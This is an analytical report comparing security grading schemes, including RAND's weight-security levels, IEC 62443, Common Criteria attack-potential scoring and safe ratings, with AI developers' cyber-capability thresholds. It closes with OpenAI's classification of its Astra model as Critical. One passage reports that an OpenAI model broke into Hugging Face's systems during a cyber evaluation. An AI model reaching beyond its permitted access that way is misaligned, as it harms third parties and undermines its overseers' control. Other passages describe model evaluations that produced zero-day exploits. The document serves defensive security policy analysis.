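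The grade also depends on what the attacker wants to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use separate levels for weights and for know-how, which they call algorithmic insights. They suggest that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks the weights are in more danger. Thieves would then find the company's weights very hard to steal and its insights fairly easy.

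### Security levels for ideas

Each of the five insight levels is matched to the same attacker class as the corresponding original level, and each adds controls to those RAND had already recommended for weights. But limiting outgoing data doesn't help when the secret fits into two sentences. Of the 44 attack vectors that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list, six are new and specific to insights, such as reading over someone's shoulder and learning secrets from former employees.

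The main defense for research secrets is compartmentalization, which means dividing them up so that few people know all of them. At level 2 this is informal, and teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 adds official compartments with lists of authorized people, requires clear desks, and bans personal devices for AI research. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, researchers work in soundproofed rooms, and the company restricts foreign travel. It may also plant false information to trace leaks. At level 5, nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments or work remotely on the protected insights, and the controls include on-site living quarters.

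These restrictions would be especially hard on AI research, where people often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Experts disagreed about whether the benefits justified the drawbacks. Those from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that some of the physical measures were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential for defending against states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what protecting a given secret from a given attacker would probably require, but leave each company to decide which secrets deserve that protection.

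### A draft standard for SL5

A nonprofit called the SL5 Task Force has begun to turn RAND's list for SL5, the top level of the scale, into detailed specifications. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as a first draft in March, uses RAND's description of an OC5 operation, with 1,000 people and $1 billion, as its threat. The draft sets out additions and changes to NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls that many high-security organizations already use. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

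Because of that timetable, the draft concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialized chips. A company that waits until it needs them will be too late. The protected network has no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights sit in smaller enclosures, each in a single building, where machines may run only code that has passed testing and carries an approved digital signature. A physical limit on outgoing data is supposed to prevent theft of the weights even if everything else fails. Anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted storage devices.

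Companies that want to train a model across several sites need to move enormous amounts of data between those sites. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit may make such training infeasible or require very different methods. They ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough against states, since that might allow a looser rule.

In 2024 RAND's experts strongly agreed that the next step should be confidential computing, in which hardware protects data even while a processor is using it, though the technology wasn't yet ready. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still find gaps in it. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for some of this protection, and commercial designs don't aim to resist physical attacks. The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without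 government help.

A detailed specification makes the benchmark easier to check, since an inspector can see whether a building has the right shielding, but it doesn't make it easier to verify that the goal has been met. Thiergart and colleagues keep RAND's cautious wording, describing SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" the top operations.

RAND considered only attackers who want to obtain the weights, whereas the new draft also covers attackers who want to tamper with AI systems or disable them. The rules for secure buildings vary depending on whether a company is mainly worried about stolen weights and encryption keys or also about sabotage and stolen ideas. A building could therefore be secure enough to stop a spy from copying a model but not from sabotaging it.

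### Levels as research targets and public commitments

Some researchers use the levels to say what a new defense is for. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) presents a way to detect theft that is meant to help move a system from SL3 to SL4. The goal is to increase the time needed to steal weights secretly from minutes or hours to days or years. An engineer can estimate that time for a particular route, whereas nobody can estimate whether a system would "likely thwart" an attacker. But the estimate covers only that route, and a company that closes it hasn't reached SL4 if a spy can still walk out with a disk that holds the weights.

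AI developers can put the levels to a more consequential use by promising to protect a model's weights to a stated level once the model reaches a certain capability. RAND had this use in mind in 2024, when it noted that developers' policies often specified which attackers a model should be safe from but contained no concrete plans for the security measures, and offered its levels as a rough blueprint.

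In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added to its safety framework a recommended security level for each capability level it considers critical. Nevo criticized the choice of SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. By RAND's definitions, SL2 would stop most opportunistic professionals but not crime syndicates or the company's own employees. The shared vocabulary lets an outsider identify which attackers DeepMind's plan leaves out, which would have been much harder if DeepMind had promised only "strong security".

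Google DeepMind has since raised its standard in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, released on April 17, 2026. According to a newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version introduces "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which supplements RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

Those are roughly the attackers that RAND puts in OC3. If the added measures were enough to stop them, the result would be SL3, so "2+" presumably means some protection against them but less than the full set of SL3 measures. That may be a sensible compromise, and it is clearly an improvement on SL2. The list of controls can be precise, but the goal is harder to interpret because RAND's scale has no attacker class between OC2 and OC3 for a "2+" system to stop.

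## Older standards that pair attackers with defenses

Security engineers were matching defenses to attackers long before RAND wrote its levels. Makers of safes, smartcards and factory control systems all needed to tell buyers how much protection they were getting. Some standards grade a defense by describing the attacker it should stop, as RAND does. Others have testers attack the product and grade it by how much effort a successful attack takes. The grading method affects how people can check a grade and what happens to that grade when attacks become easier.

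### Factories and power plants

ISA/IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the computers that run factories, power stations and water plants. The International Society of Automation and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it. As PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* explains, the series defines its levels by the means, resources, skills and motivation of the attacker. Level 0 requires no protection. OT Security Notes (2026) adds typical attackers for the other four:

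| Level | The attack it should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violation | People who make mistakes |
| 2 | Simple means, low resources, generic skills, low motivation | Amateurs using other people's tools; disgruntled employees |
| 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to industrial control, moderate motivation | Hacktivists; organized crime |
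| 4 | Sophisticated means, extended resources, skills specific to industrial control, high motivation | Nation-states |

The definitions contain no numbers, so two plant owners could interpret "moderate resources" very differently. RAND, by contrast, limits an OC3 operation to ten professionals and $1 million. Levels 3 and 4 differ only in resources and motivation, so the boundary between them depends entirely on how readers interpret words like "moderate". RAND also uses the abbreviation SL, but its levels mean something different. A disgruntled employee is a typical level 2 attacker in the table above, but RAND puts insiders in OC3.

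The standard is better than most at separating the security a plant needs from what its equipment can provide and what it actually has, because it rates all three on the same scale. According to IEC, a plant's owner divides the equipment into zones according to risk, assesses each zone and the connections between zones, and gives each a target level. The capability level is what a product or system can provide if it is set up properly. The achieved level is what the installed system actually provides, and so what an attacker faces. For example, an owner might set a target of 3 for the zone that controls a boiler and buy a controller capable of level 3, but if a technician leaves the factory password in place, the achieved level will be lower.

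The standard also doesn't force a system into a single grade. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013) sets out seven basic requirements and grades a system separately on each:

- identifying users and devices
- controlling what they may do
- protecting the system from tampering
- keeping data confidential
- restricting the flow of data
- responding to events in time
- keeping the system available

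The result is a list of seven scores, which engineers call a vector. In *Security Assurance Levels*, Gilsinn and Schierholz contrast this approach with safety engineering, which had used a single number for almost two decades. A single number works better for safety than for security, presumably because an attacker looks for the weakest part of a system, while breakdowns are random.

A vector keeps information that RAND's single level discards. A plant that scores 4 on restricting data flow and 1 on identifying users has a different weakness from one with the opposite scores, though both would be level 1 if only the lowest score counted. But vectors are hard to rank, for the same reason as attackers who differ in skill, money and access. Five possible scores on each of seven requirements also give 78,125 possible vectors, too many to test attackers against each one. The scores cover only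 what the control system can do, not how carefully the plant chooses its staff.

### The Defense Science Board's six tiers

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) is closer to RAND's scale, since its main concern is states. The Board advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its task force heard more than 50 briefings over 18 months and sorted attackers into six tiers, mainly according to whether they use known vulnerabilities, discover new ones or create them. It then recommended a different response to each pair of tiers:

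| Tiers | Attackers | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Tier I attackers run code that others wrote. Tier II attackers write their own tools for publicly known flaws. | Ordinary defenses can stop them if properly carried out. |
| III and IV | Both tiers find and use unknown flaws. Tier IV consists of larger, well-funded criminal or state teams. | Keep raising defenses, and plan for limiting the damage when they fail. |
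| V and VI | States that plant flaws in products during design, manufacture or delivery. Tier VI states also use spies, bribery and blackmail, and can run many such operations at once. | Deter them with the threat of retaliation, and fully protect only selected forces. |

RAND keeps adding defenses at its higher levels as attackers get stronger. The Board stopped expecting defenses to succeed at Tier V, because it thought protecting every military system from the most advanced attacks was neither feasible nor affordable. It recommended reserving the strongest protection for nuclear forces and a small part of conventional forces. For example, the Air Force might pick 20 aircraft from a fleet of hundreds and keep them entirely separate from the rest.

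A Soviet operation during the Cold War shows why the Board was so pessimistic about the top tiers. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen typewriters reached US diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad with a hidden device inside that transmitted almost every keystroke. The United States learned of them only because another country's intelligence service tipped it off. Even then, about 25 engineers working six days a week needed X-rays to find the device.

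A tier describes the most an attacker can do, which may be much more than it does in a particular attack. The Board expected advanced states to use the simplest method that works, to avoid exposing their best techniques. A break-in with a downloaded tool could therefore come from a teenager or a Tier VI state.

The Board's claim about the bottom tiers was easier to test, and the results were poor. Red teams, which are friendly hackers who test defenses, invariably got into Defense Department networks with Tier I and II methods. During military exercises they caused so much disruption that the organizers typically had to restart without the cyberattack. The Board blamed poor upkeep and a lack of discipline. If that was the cause, the networks never had the properly executed defenses it had in mind. It pointed to large defense contractors as a model, since they audited their networks regularly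 and reported failures to their boards of directors. But it admitted that even these companies weren't perfect against the lower tiers, so saying that defenses "can stop" those tiers was probably too strong.

### Points for effort

Common Criteria, an international system for certifying the security of IT products, starts from the attack instead of the attacker. An independent evaluator looks for ways to break a product and scores how demanding each successful attack is. The total is the "attack potential" needed. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the evaluators' manual, gives these points:

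| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 as the limit rises month by month to six; anything longer 19 |
| General expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access, or none needed 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
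| Equipment | Standard 0; specialized 4; custom-made ("bespoke") 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

"Restricted" knowledge is the kind a company shares under a confidentiality agreement, while only a few individuals have "critical" knowledge. "Easy" opportunity means the attack needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies of the product. If the attacker can never get enough access, the attack is impossible and gets no score.

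A product's maker claims resistance at one of five levels, VAN.1 to VAN.5, and a successful attack with too low a score disproves the claim:

| Points needed | Attack potential | Claims that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | None |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.1 and VAN.2 |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | Up to VAN.3 |
| 20 to 24 | High | Up to VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

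If a maker claims VAN.5 and an evaluator finds a successful attack worth 21 points, the product fails, though it could still qualify for VAN.4.

In one of the manual's examples, users log in at terminals with a number of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and runs such as 3456 aren't allowed. If a user chooses four digits, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, minus 14 rising or falling runs, or 5,026 in all. A terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without triggering the lock. On average the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours.

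That gets 1 point for time. The attacker can be a layman with public information and standard equipment, which adds no points, and easy access adds 1. The total of 2 is rated Basic, so the login system fails at every level.

The manual itself gives a total of 1 and describes the attack as below Basic, although its table has no such grade. A strict evaluator could reach 5, because "easy" opportunity allows at most one day at a terminal and the attack took 42 hours, which makes the opportunity "moderate" and adds 4 points. All three totals lead to the same verdict, but the same disagreement near a cut-off would change the grade.

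Very different attackers can also get the same total. A layman who spends almost six months on an attack with public information and unlimited access scores 17, as does an expert with critical inside knowledge who needs only a day. Both attacks are rated Moderate, much as RAND puts a crime syndicate and a lone insider in the same class.

Unlike the industrial levels, the points leave out motivation. The manual says that a motivated attacker may acquire more skill and equipment, but that motivation is hard to turn into a probability of attack except at the extremes. Leaving it out makes the score more useful for comparing products, because the score doesn't depend on how much anyone wants what a product protects.

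### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general points combine the work of finding an attack and carrying it out. For smartcards, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores the two separately and then adds the scores, because an attack becomes much easier to repeat once someone publishes a script for it.

GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, compares the two systems. Under the smartcard rules, more than four months of work earns 6 points if spent discovering an attack but 10 if spent carrying it out. This makes sense for bank cards, because thieves who need months for each card may never recover their costs, whereas a method that took months to find but works in minutes threatens every card of that type.

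According to the comparison, the method also has limits for devices connected to the internet. Attackers can reach these devices from anywhere, and GlobalPlatform calls the ability to scale up an attack "catastrophic". Manufacturers can often patch the devices regularly, which they usually can't do with a card in someone's wallet. The existing method also largely ignores attacks made up of several parts, which include most attacks on company networks.

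### Minutes against a tool kit

Safe grades are easier to understand. UL (2009), the American product-testing organization, lists classes of burglary-resistant safe from TL-15 to TXTL-60X6. According to the retailer Safes and More, TL means the safe resists ordinary hand and power tools, TR adds cutting torches and TX adds explosives. The number after the hyphen is how many minutes the safe must resist attack, and X6 means testers attack the body as well as the door.

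The minutes are net working time, according to Safe & Vault Store, so pauses to plan or change tools don't count. *UL Rated Safes*, from another retailer, American Security Safes, describes the test for RSC Level II, one of the lower grades. Two testers have ten minutes and a list of permitted tools, including hammers of up to eight pounds and pry bars of up to five feet. The safe fails if they get past the lock or make an opening of at least six square inches.

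Some grades involve no test. Safe & Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings* defines a C-rated safe as a half-inch-thick steel box with an inch-thick door and a lock. A buyer can measure the steel but can't tell from the rating how long the safe would keep a burglar out.

Even a safe's tested grade means little without an alarm. Dean Safe says that a five-minute rating can stop an opportunistic burglar who wants to leave before the alarm company calls the police, but not a well-equipped crew with plenty of time. If the police take 20 minutes to arrive, a TL-15 safe may be empty by then, while a TL-30 safe should still be closed. In an unattended warehouse with no alarm, burglars will eventually open either one. A computer network's defenses also depend on someone noticing the attack and responding before it succeeds.

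Safe grades can't be ranked in a single order either. A TL-30 safe must resist ordinary tools for longer than a TRTL-15X6 safe, but the TRTL-15X6 must also resist torches and protect its sides and back. Which safe is harder to break into depends on the burglar's tools and whether the back of the safe is against a wall.

### Described and measured hardness

The industrial levels, the Defense Science Board's tiers and RAND's levels all describe the attacker that a defense should stop. This lets a plant's owner choose a level before there is anything to test, and one level can cover hacking, sabotage and much else. It also suits how people choose security, since they usually start with an idea of whom they fear.

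Such a grade can become circular, however. Suppose a level 3 network is defined as one that stops attackers with moderate resources. If such an attacker gets in, the network wasn't at level 3, and nobody has learned anything about what the attacker can do to level 3 networks. A table of attackers against defenses would have the same problem if its columns meant "stops attacker 1", "stops attacker 2" and so on. Some of its cells would be fixed by definition, so no experiment could change them.

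Auditors avoid the circularity by checking features. Wypior, in *IEC62443*, counts 30 further requirements or enhancements that a control system needs to move from level 2 to level 3. This defines level 3 without reference to who breaks in, but as with RAND's lists of controls, meeting every requirement doesn't prove that the system stops the attackers in the definition. A C-rated safe has the same weakness, since an inch of steel in the door doesn't guarantee that it will keep a burglar out.

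Measured effort connects the grade to an attack that somebody tried or at least worked out. It gives testers a quantity, such as 17 points or 30 minutes, that they can compare across attackers, including those with an AI model, so it might be a better scale of hardness for judging AI.

However, a measurement covers only the attacks that the testers thought of. If the easiest attack an evaluator finds rates 17 points, the evaluator may have missed one with a lower rating. Under the Common Criteria manual, evaluators at the lowest two levels should know about flaws reported in security bulletins and mailing lists. From VAN.3 upward, they must also search conference papers and university theses. A product could therefore keep a low-level certificate even if a thesis already described how to break it.

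Common Criteria scores partly depend on expert judgment, as RAND's do, because evaluators often estimate how long an attack would take instead of carrying out all of it. Safe ratings come closest to direct measurement because testers actually attack the safes.

Scale is another problem. A safe is one object, and Common Criteria normally evaluates one product in an assumed setting, but a hospital's network has thousands of devices and employees. How hard the network is to break into depends on how they fit together. According to the manual, several flaws that each look hard to exploit may add up to a lower overall rating, because one can make another easier to use. Measuring the effort needed to break into a whole organization would require a realistic attack on it or on a good copy of it.

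### How well grades predict real attacks

The Defense Science Board's task force spent months searching businesses, universities and government for a measure that could determine or predict a system's security, and found none. One reason it gave is that a few altered bits can disable a weapon, while millions of altered bits in a less important program may do little harm. Another is that organizations often don't know when someone has broken in, a difficulty RAND also noted with intrusions by states.

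The Common Criteria manual states that its scoring values are "not mathematically proven" and that evaluators may need to adjust them for different technologies and environments. It describes the points as a guide that can't account for every circumstance.

Certified products can still have flaws. Microsoft kept issuing security patches for certified versions of Windows, as the encyclopedia article *Common Criteria* notes. The flaws don't show that the ratings were wrong, because a certificate can be limited to certain security features, a certain environment and attackers of a certain strength, and evaluators examine the product only to a certain depth. But a buyer who takes "certified" to mean "hard to break into" is assuming much more than anyone tested.

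Counting attacks wouldn't show whether higher-rated safes are harder to break into either. Jewelers buy better safes than most people because thieves want what is inside, so thieves may attack TL-30 safes more often than cheap ones. A fair test would compare how often attacks succeed against each grade, which requires records of failed attacks too. It would also have to account for the attackers' skill, since professional burglars are unlikely to target a cheap safe in a garage.

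### When attacks get cheaper

Under Common Criteria, an easier attack should lower a product's score. Suppose breaking a product takes six weeks, an expert, restricted information, easy access and standard equipment. The score is 7 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 17 points, so the attack is rated Moderate and the product can keep a VAN.3 certificate. If an AI model lets a proficient person do the same in a week, the score falls to 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 8. That attack is rated Basic, so the product fails at every level, even though it hasn't changed.

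An evaluator could also use the manual's definitions to score the AI model itself. Bespoke equipment includes tools so specialized that their distribution is controlled, and a powerful model that its developer shares with only a few partners would presumably count. It would add 7 points, bringing the total to 15 and keeping the attack in the Moderate range. Once the developer released the model to everyone, it would become standard equipment, which adds no points, and the attack would be Basic. Releasing a model could therefore lower the rating of every product it helps to attack.

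In practice, a rating changes only after somebody redoes the evaluation. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) recommends a new search for public vulnerabilities if the last one was done 30 days or more before the final version of the certifier's review. This helps keep the certificate current when it is issued, but it doesn't catch vulnerabilities published over the following year.

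The scoring rules change more slowly. Common Criteria (2022) was the first major revision since 2017, although the organization behind it also publishes corrections and interpretations between editions. Guidance for particular products can change faster. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, released version 1.2 of *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* in August 2023 and version 2 in February 2025. The general manual still gives hundreds of PCs linked over the internet as an example of specialized equipment, though almost anyone can now rent that much computing power by the hour.

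With a described scale, the change is harder to notice. ISASecure, which certifies products against the industrial standard, distributes a guide that says attackers' means, resources, skills and motivation have all increased significantly over two decades. The standard defines its levels by those four attributes. If an attacker with moderate resources can now do what once took a state's budget, a plant with the level 3 controls may no longer stop a level 3 attacker, even though it still passes its audit. IEC can fix this by revising the requirements, but it leaves each edition unchanged until a set date and only then decides whether to confirm, amend, replace or withdraw it.

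Owners can respond sooner by targeting a higher level on the existing scale. The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) recommends level 2 as the minimum, because level 1 protects only against casual or accidental misuse.

A safe's grade is the most stable of all because it refers to a fixed test. A TL-30 label earned in 2009 means that the safe withstood the permitted tools for 30 minutes, and this remains true even if burglars later get a much faster cutting tool. The label would then be less useful until UL added the new tool to the list.

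Under the Defense Science Board's tiers, an attack that became easier would count as a change in the attacker. In 2013, the ability to discover new vulnerabilities separated Tier III from the tiers below. An amateur who could do this with an AI model would move up from Tier I, and the network's grade would stay the same. Under Common Criteria, the amateur's rating would stay the same and the product's grade would fall. Either method can work, but anyone combining a scale of attackers with a scale of defenses has to choose one to avoid counting the same help from AI twice.

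## Where AI developers' thresholds already mention hardened targets

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum set out the cyber thresholds of six AI developers side by side. None of the six grades targets on a scale like RAND's, but several mention how well defended a target is. Microsoft specifies both an attacker and a target in one clause. OpenAI had to apply its wording in August and September 2026, when it had to decide whether a new model could defeat "hardened" systems.

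### What the developers agree on

According to the Forum, the thresholds have converged on two dangers. One is a model that significantly helps people with little security expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is a model that carries out a whole attack without human intervention. Neither description specifies a target, although some companies add one to the second.

Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker. This refers indirectly to defenses, since published flaws don't work on fully patched software. The marker is rough, though, because a zero-day is usually harder to find in a leading browser than in an abandoned hobby project.

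Some frameworks mention defenses directly, with words such as "patched", "hardened" or "state of the art". The Forum suggests companies may need to agree on what "state of the art" security is.

The members also agreed that a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so developers should weigh many results together. The Forum suggests checking whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at five tasks: planning attacks, finding zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target on its own. Only the last task specifies a kind of target. It remains unclear which combination of results is enough.

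### Placing the thresholds on two axes

This table breaks the wording that the Forum collected into its parts. Where a threshold offers alternative conditions, each has its own row.

| Threshold | Attacker | Target | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A "moderately skilled actor", for example with undergraduate-level knowledge of attacks | Not specified | Finding new, high-value flaws and automating their use |
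| Anthropic, before version 3.0 | Not specified | Not specified | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Not specified | Not specified | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | None (automated) | A corporate-scale network with best-practice protection | Compromising it from start to finish |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | None (automated) | Popular software that follows best practice | Reliably exploiting critical zero-days before defenders can fix them |
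| Microsoft, High | A "low-to-medium skilled actor" | Critical infrastructure, as one example | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft, Critical (1) | A low-skilled actor | Not specified | Finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities |
| Microsoft, Critical (2) | A well-resourced expert | "Hardened targets" | New and effective strategies |
| OpenAI, High (1) | None (automated) | "Reasonably hardened targets" | Whole operations |
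| OpenAI, High (2) | None (automated) | Not specified | Finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real operations |
| OpenAI, Critical (1) | None (automated) | "Many hardened real-world critical systems" | Working zero-day exploits of all severity levels |
| OpenAI, Critical (2) | None, beyond someone to set a general goal | "Hardened targets" | New strategies, carried out from start to finish |

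The table gives the wording as of January 2026. Anthropic has since moved to version 3.0 of its policy and Google DeepMind to version 3.1 of its framework, so their rows describe the earlier versions. OpenAI repeated its two Critical conditions in September.

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, refers to "unsecured or secured targets". The phrase mentions security but doesn't set a level, since it covers everything from an open server to a well-guarded bank.

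Amazon's threshold is fairly specific about the attacker. But "high-value" describes a flaw's worth, which depends partly on how many people use the software and for what. A valuable flaw can be easy to find if nobody has looked for it.

Meta gives the most concrete description of a target. Its examples of best practice are full patching and multi-factor authentication, both of which an outsider could check. Yet RAND lists similar measures even at SL1, so a network could come close to matching Meta's examples with security that RAND expects to stop only amateurs. Meta's wording is unclear on this point, but it may well mean something stronger, since best practice normally covers far more than two measures.

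Microsoft's second Critical condition is an exception to the Forum's finding that frameworks generally leave out the strongest attackers. The two Critical conditions still leave a gap between them, which would show up as an empty cell in a table of attackers and targets. A model might help moderately skilled hackers break into hardened banks but do little for beginners or for experts who could already do it. Read literally, neither condition would cover that model. Microsoft's High level probably would, but the company would then be rating a serious new danger at the lower of its top two levels.

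The choice of axis can exclude real attacks, such as the campaign in which an attacker used AI against poorly protected FortiGate firewalls. Amazon's threshold wouldn't cover that campaign because the attacker needed no new flaws. Meta's and OpenAI's clauses about well-protected targets wouldn't cover it either, because the firewalls' owners had left weak passwords in place. Google DeepMind's threshold might cover it if the expected damage across all the affected networks were large enough.

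A threshold based on harm has the advantage that it can count many small break-ins as well as one large one. But testers can't observe expected harm in a laboratory, so the developer has to estimate it, and an outsider who sees only the conclusion can't tell which assumptions mattered.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing such harm, and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates a new way of causing such harm, with no ready precedent. It also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified those safeguards and security controls.

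For whole attacks, the two levels differ mainly in the target and the method. High requires automated operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, while Critical requires new strategies against "hardened" ones. The framework's main text defines neither term, so two careful readers could agree on everything a model did in a test but disagree about its level.

Neither level specifies an attacker, which makes some sense if the model carries out the whole attack itself, though attackers would still differ in how much computing time they could afford. The framework mentions attackers in its description of the risk instead, warning that a single actor could hack military or industrial systems.

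The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and can choose to ask outside experts for an opinion. For automated tests, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. The group isn't bound by them, and the decision also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

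### How Astra became Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. This followed the framework, under which OpenAI starts preparing safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

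Another OpenAI model had added to the concern about Astra by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, while others continued under the new controls. Whether this amounted to the promised halt depends on whether those controls count as the Critical standard that the framework required OpenAI to specify first.

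On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later, OpenAI released it as the company's first Critical model, after judging that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The company initially limited the model's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but the September decision still used the 2025 conditions. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its newer training practices as still in progress. OpenAI was still using the Critical level in November, when its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) included a section on the tests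 for it.

### The evidence that the targets were hardened

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) combines automated tests, attacks on real products and testing by an outside company. The automated tests mostly measure skill. In ExploitBench, a model gets 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and must turn them into working exploits. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

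The software in ExploitBench keeps many of the protections of an ordinary release, but it isn't a complete browser. The model also gets a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it. Astra's training data probably included some of these flaws. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it was given, then succeeded with another it recalled.

To get around this, OpenAI built a version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though the target was still one component of a browser.

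Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, had 22 challenges based on the kinds of software that OpenAI uses in its own systems. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 challenges, fewer than half, and Sol on one. OpenAI treats this software as a first layer of defense and says its security doesn't depend on it, because further layers of protection surround it.

The attacks on real products are much more relevant to the threshold. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's kernel, the core that controls the rest of the machine. Astra also had ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, additional AI agents working on parts of the task. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

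Astra used a previously unknown flaw to gain full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours. OpenAI describes the system as having a "hardened configuration" but doesn't disclose the details or name the product.

The browser took longer. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that broke out of it and ran commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the official stable release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release. It succeeded after another 12 hours.

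That mistake shows how easily a target can be less protected than it looks. The OpenAI specialists who set up the test noticed the missing protections only after Astra had succeeded. If they had never noticed, the company could have reported in good faith that its model had defeated a hardened browser. The second attempt removes most of the doubt. A person told Astra what to do next, but an attacker without any expertise could have given the same instruction.

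The outside tester, Irregular, tried Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for Sol. Its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

### Did this meet the wording?

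OpenAI summarized its finding by saying that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many "well-protected systems" without step-by-step guidance. This paraphrases the first Critical condition, but it replaces "hardened" with another undefined term and leaves out the word "critical".

The evidence for working without human guidance is strong. The evidence for "many" systems is reasonable if Irregular's successes count alongside OpenAI's two. Plenty of critical organizations depend on browsers and operating systems, so a flaw in one of these products can put many of them at risk, even though a browser isn't a critical system in the way a power grid is.

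"Hardened" is harder to judge because it can mean either difficult to break or better protected than usual. The current release of a leading browser surely meets the first definition, since its maker and many outside researchers have spent years looking for flaws. It doesn't meet the second, because anyone who installs updates has that release. To qualify, it would need something more, such as optional protections that most users leave off.

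The same ambiguity makes it difficult to reconcile OpenAI's tests with Irregular's. OpenAI reports success against hardened software, while Irregular reports no success against fully hardened targets. Both can be true if "fully" refers to additional protections, which seems the most likely explanation. OpenAI's documents also use "reasonably hardened" in the High threshold, which makes three grades of hardness with no published boundary between them.

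The second Critical condition concerns whole attacks, of which breaking a browser is only one stage. The closest evidence in the system card is another of Irregular's tests, which measures long attacks. Astra completed nine of ten scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has since examined whole attacks on a simulated company network.

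A model needs to meet only one of the two conditions, so the classification doesn't depend on the second. OpenAI's decision looks reasonable under the first. If anything, OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, since it could have cited Irregular's result to argue that Astra had not yet defeated a hardened target.

### Expert judgment or a fixed definition

The best reason to let experts decide what counts as "hardened" is that defenses change. The Forum notes that new flaws keep appearing while developers patch old ones, and that a capability that is advanced today may later become routine defensive practice. A company that defined the term by a list of protections in 2025 might now be testing its models against defenses that many attackers know how to beat.

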